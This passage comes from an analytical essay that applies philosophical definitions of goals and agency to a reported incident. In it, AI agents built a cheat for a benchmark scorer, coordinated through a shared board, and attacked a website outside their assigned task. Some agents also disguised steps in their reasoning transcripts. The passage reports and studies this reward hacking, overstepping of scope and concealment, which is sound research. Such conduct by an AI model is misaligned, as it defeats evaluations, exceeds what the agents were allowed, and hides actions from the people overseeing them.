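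That conclusion fits what the agents had already achieved. They had a universal cheat for the benchmark within four hours, according to Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by one of the investigators. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained their answers and would disqualify them. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented this check, so the cheat would have worked.

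An observer who followed Dennett's rule and assumed the agents' beliefs were true would find the attack pointless. The attack makes sense only given the agents' false belief, which they formed by reading the paper that describes the benchmark. Levine makes the general point with the pizza drone, which is unsafe if its map mislabels a highway as the delivery address, no matter how friendly its goal is.

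Ward and colleagues' definition of intention separates the two possible motives well. If the agents had attacked to get the answers, already having them should have removed their reason to attack, but they attacked anyway. In a further experiment, researchers could tell new agents truthfully how the scorer works and see whether they still attack. However, as with GPT-4 and the explosive, telling them this might change their behaviour for other reasons, for example by making them suspect a test.

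MEG could identify the goal only if the observer chose the right target. An agent given an impossible exercise cannot affect whether it solves it, so its score for "solving the exercise" is zero. Its score for "getting a passing mark" could be high, because cheating does affect the mark. An observer who treated these as the same outcome would miss the goal that explains the attack. The observer's model would also have to include the agents' false belief. Otherwise, their failure to use a working cheat would look like a lack of interest in passing.

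The other definitions are less useful here. Under a definition based on negative feedback or stability, the agents' persistence in working around obstacles is evidence of some goal, but one week of events doesn't show which outcome they would have returned to after a disturbance. A definition based on utility functions doesn't help, because some utility function fits any episode. For structural evidence, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning in words, but they relied heavily on often unreliable AI tools to read them. In roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, the agents had also disguised some of their steps, though only on a small scale.

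The goal of hacking the site and the goal of passing the exercise had different origins. Levine attributes the first to another AI agent, and METR's findings partly support this. The attack grew out of work on fooling the scorer, much of which one agent coordinated. That agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and nine of thirty randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that originated with it. The goal of passing the exercise came from the task OpenAI had set and whatever training had taught the agents about scores. The attack was a means to that goal, and no human had asked for it. METR also reports that agents joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned task.

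Some of the behaviour is easier to predict by treating the group as the agent. Agents risked failing their own exercises to run experiments that would inform the others. An observer who expected each agent to maximise its own score would not have predicted this. Jørgensen and colleagues require this kind of evidence for a collective agent. Treating the group as one agent does not fit all of the behaviour, as at least one agent refused to take part in the attack because it judged it to be malicious. However, most of the agents using the board at the height of the attack had joined in.

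The incident also raises a problem for Drexler's proposal, because each agent began with a bounded task and was supposed to work alone. It doesn't refute the proposal, since these were persistent agents rather than the limited services Drexler had in mind. But it shows that bounded tasks are not enough to keep systems' goals separate if the systems can find a way to communicate.
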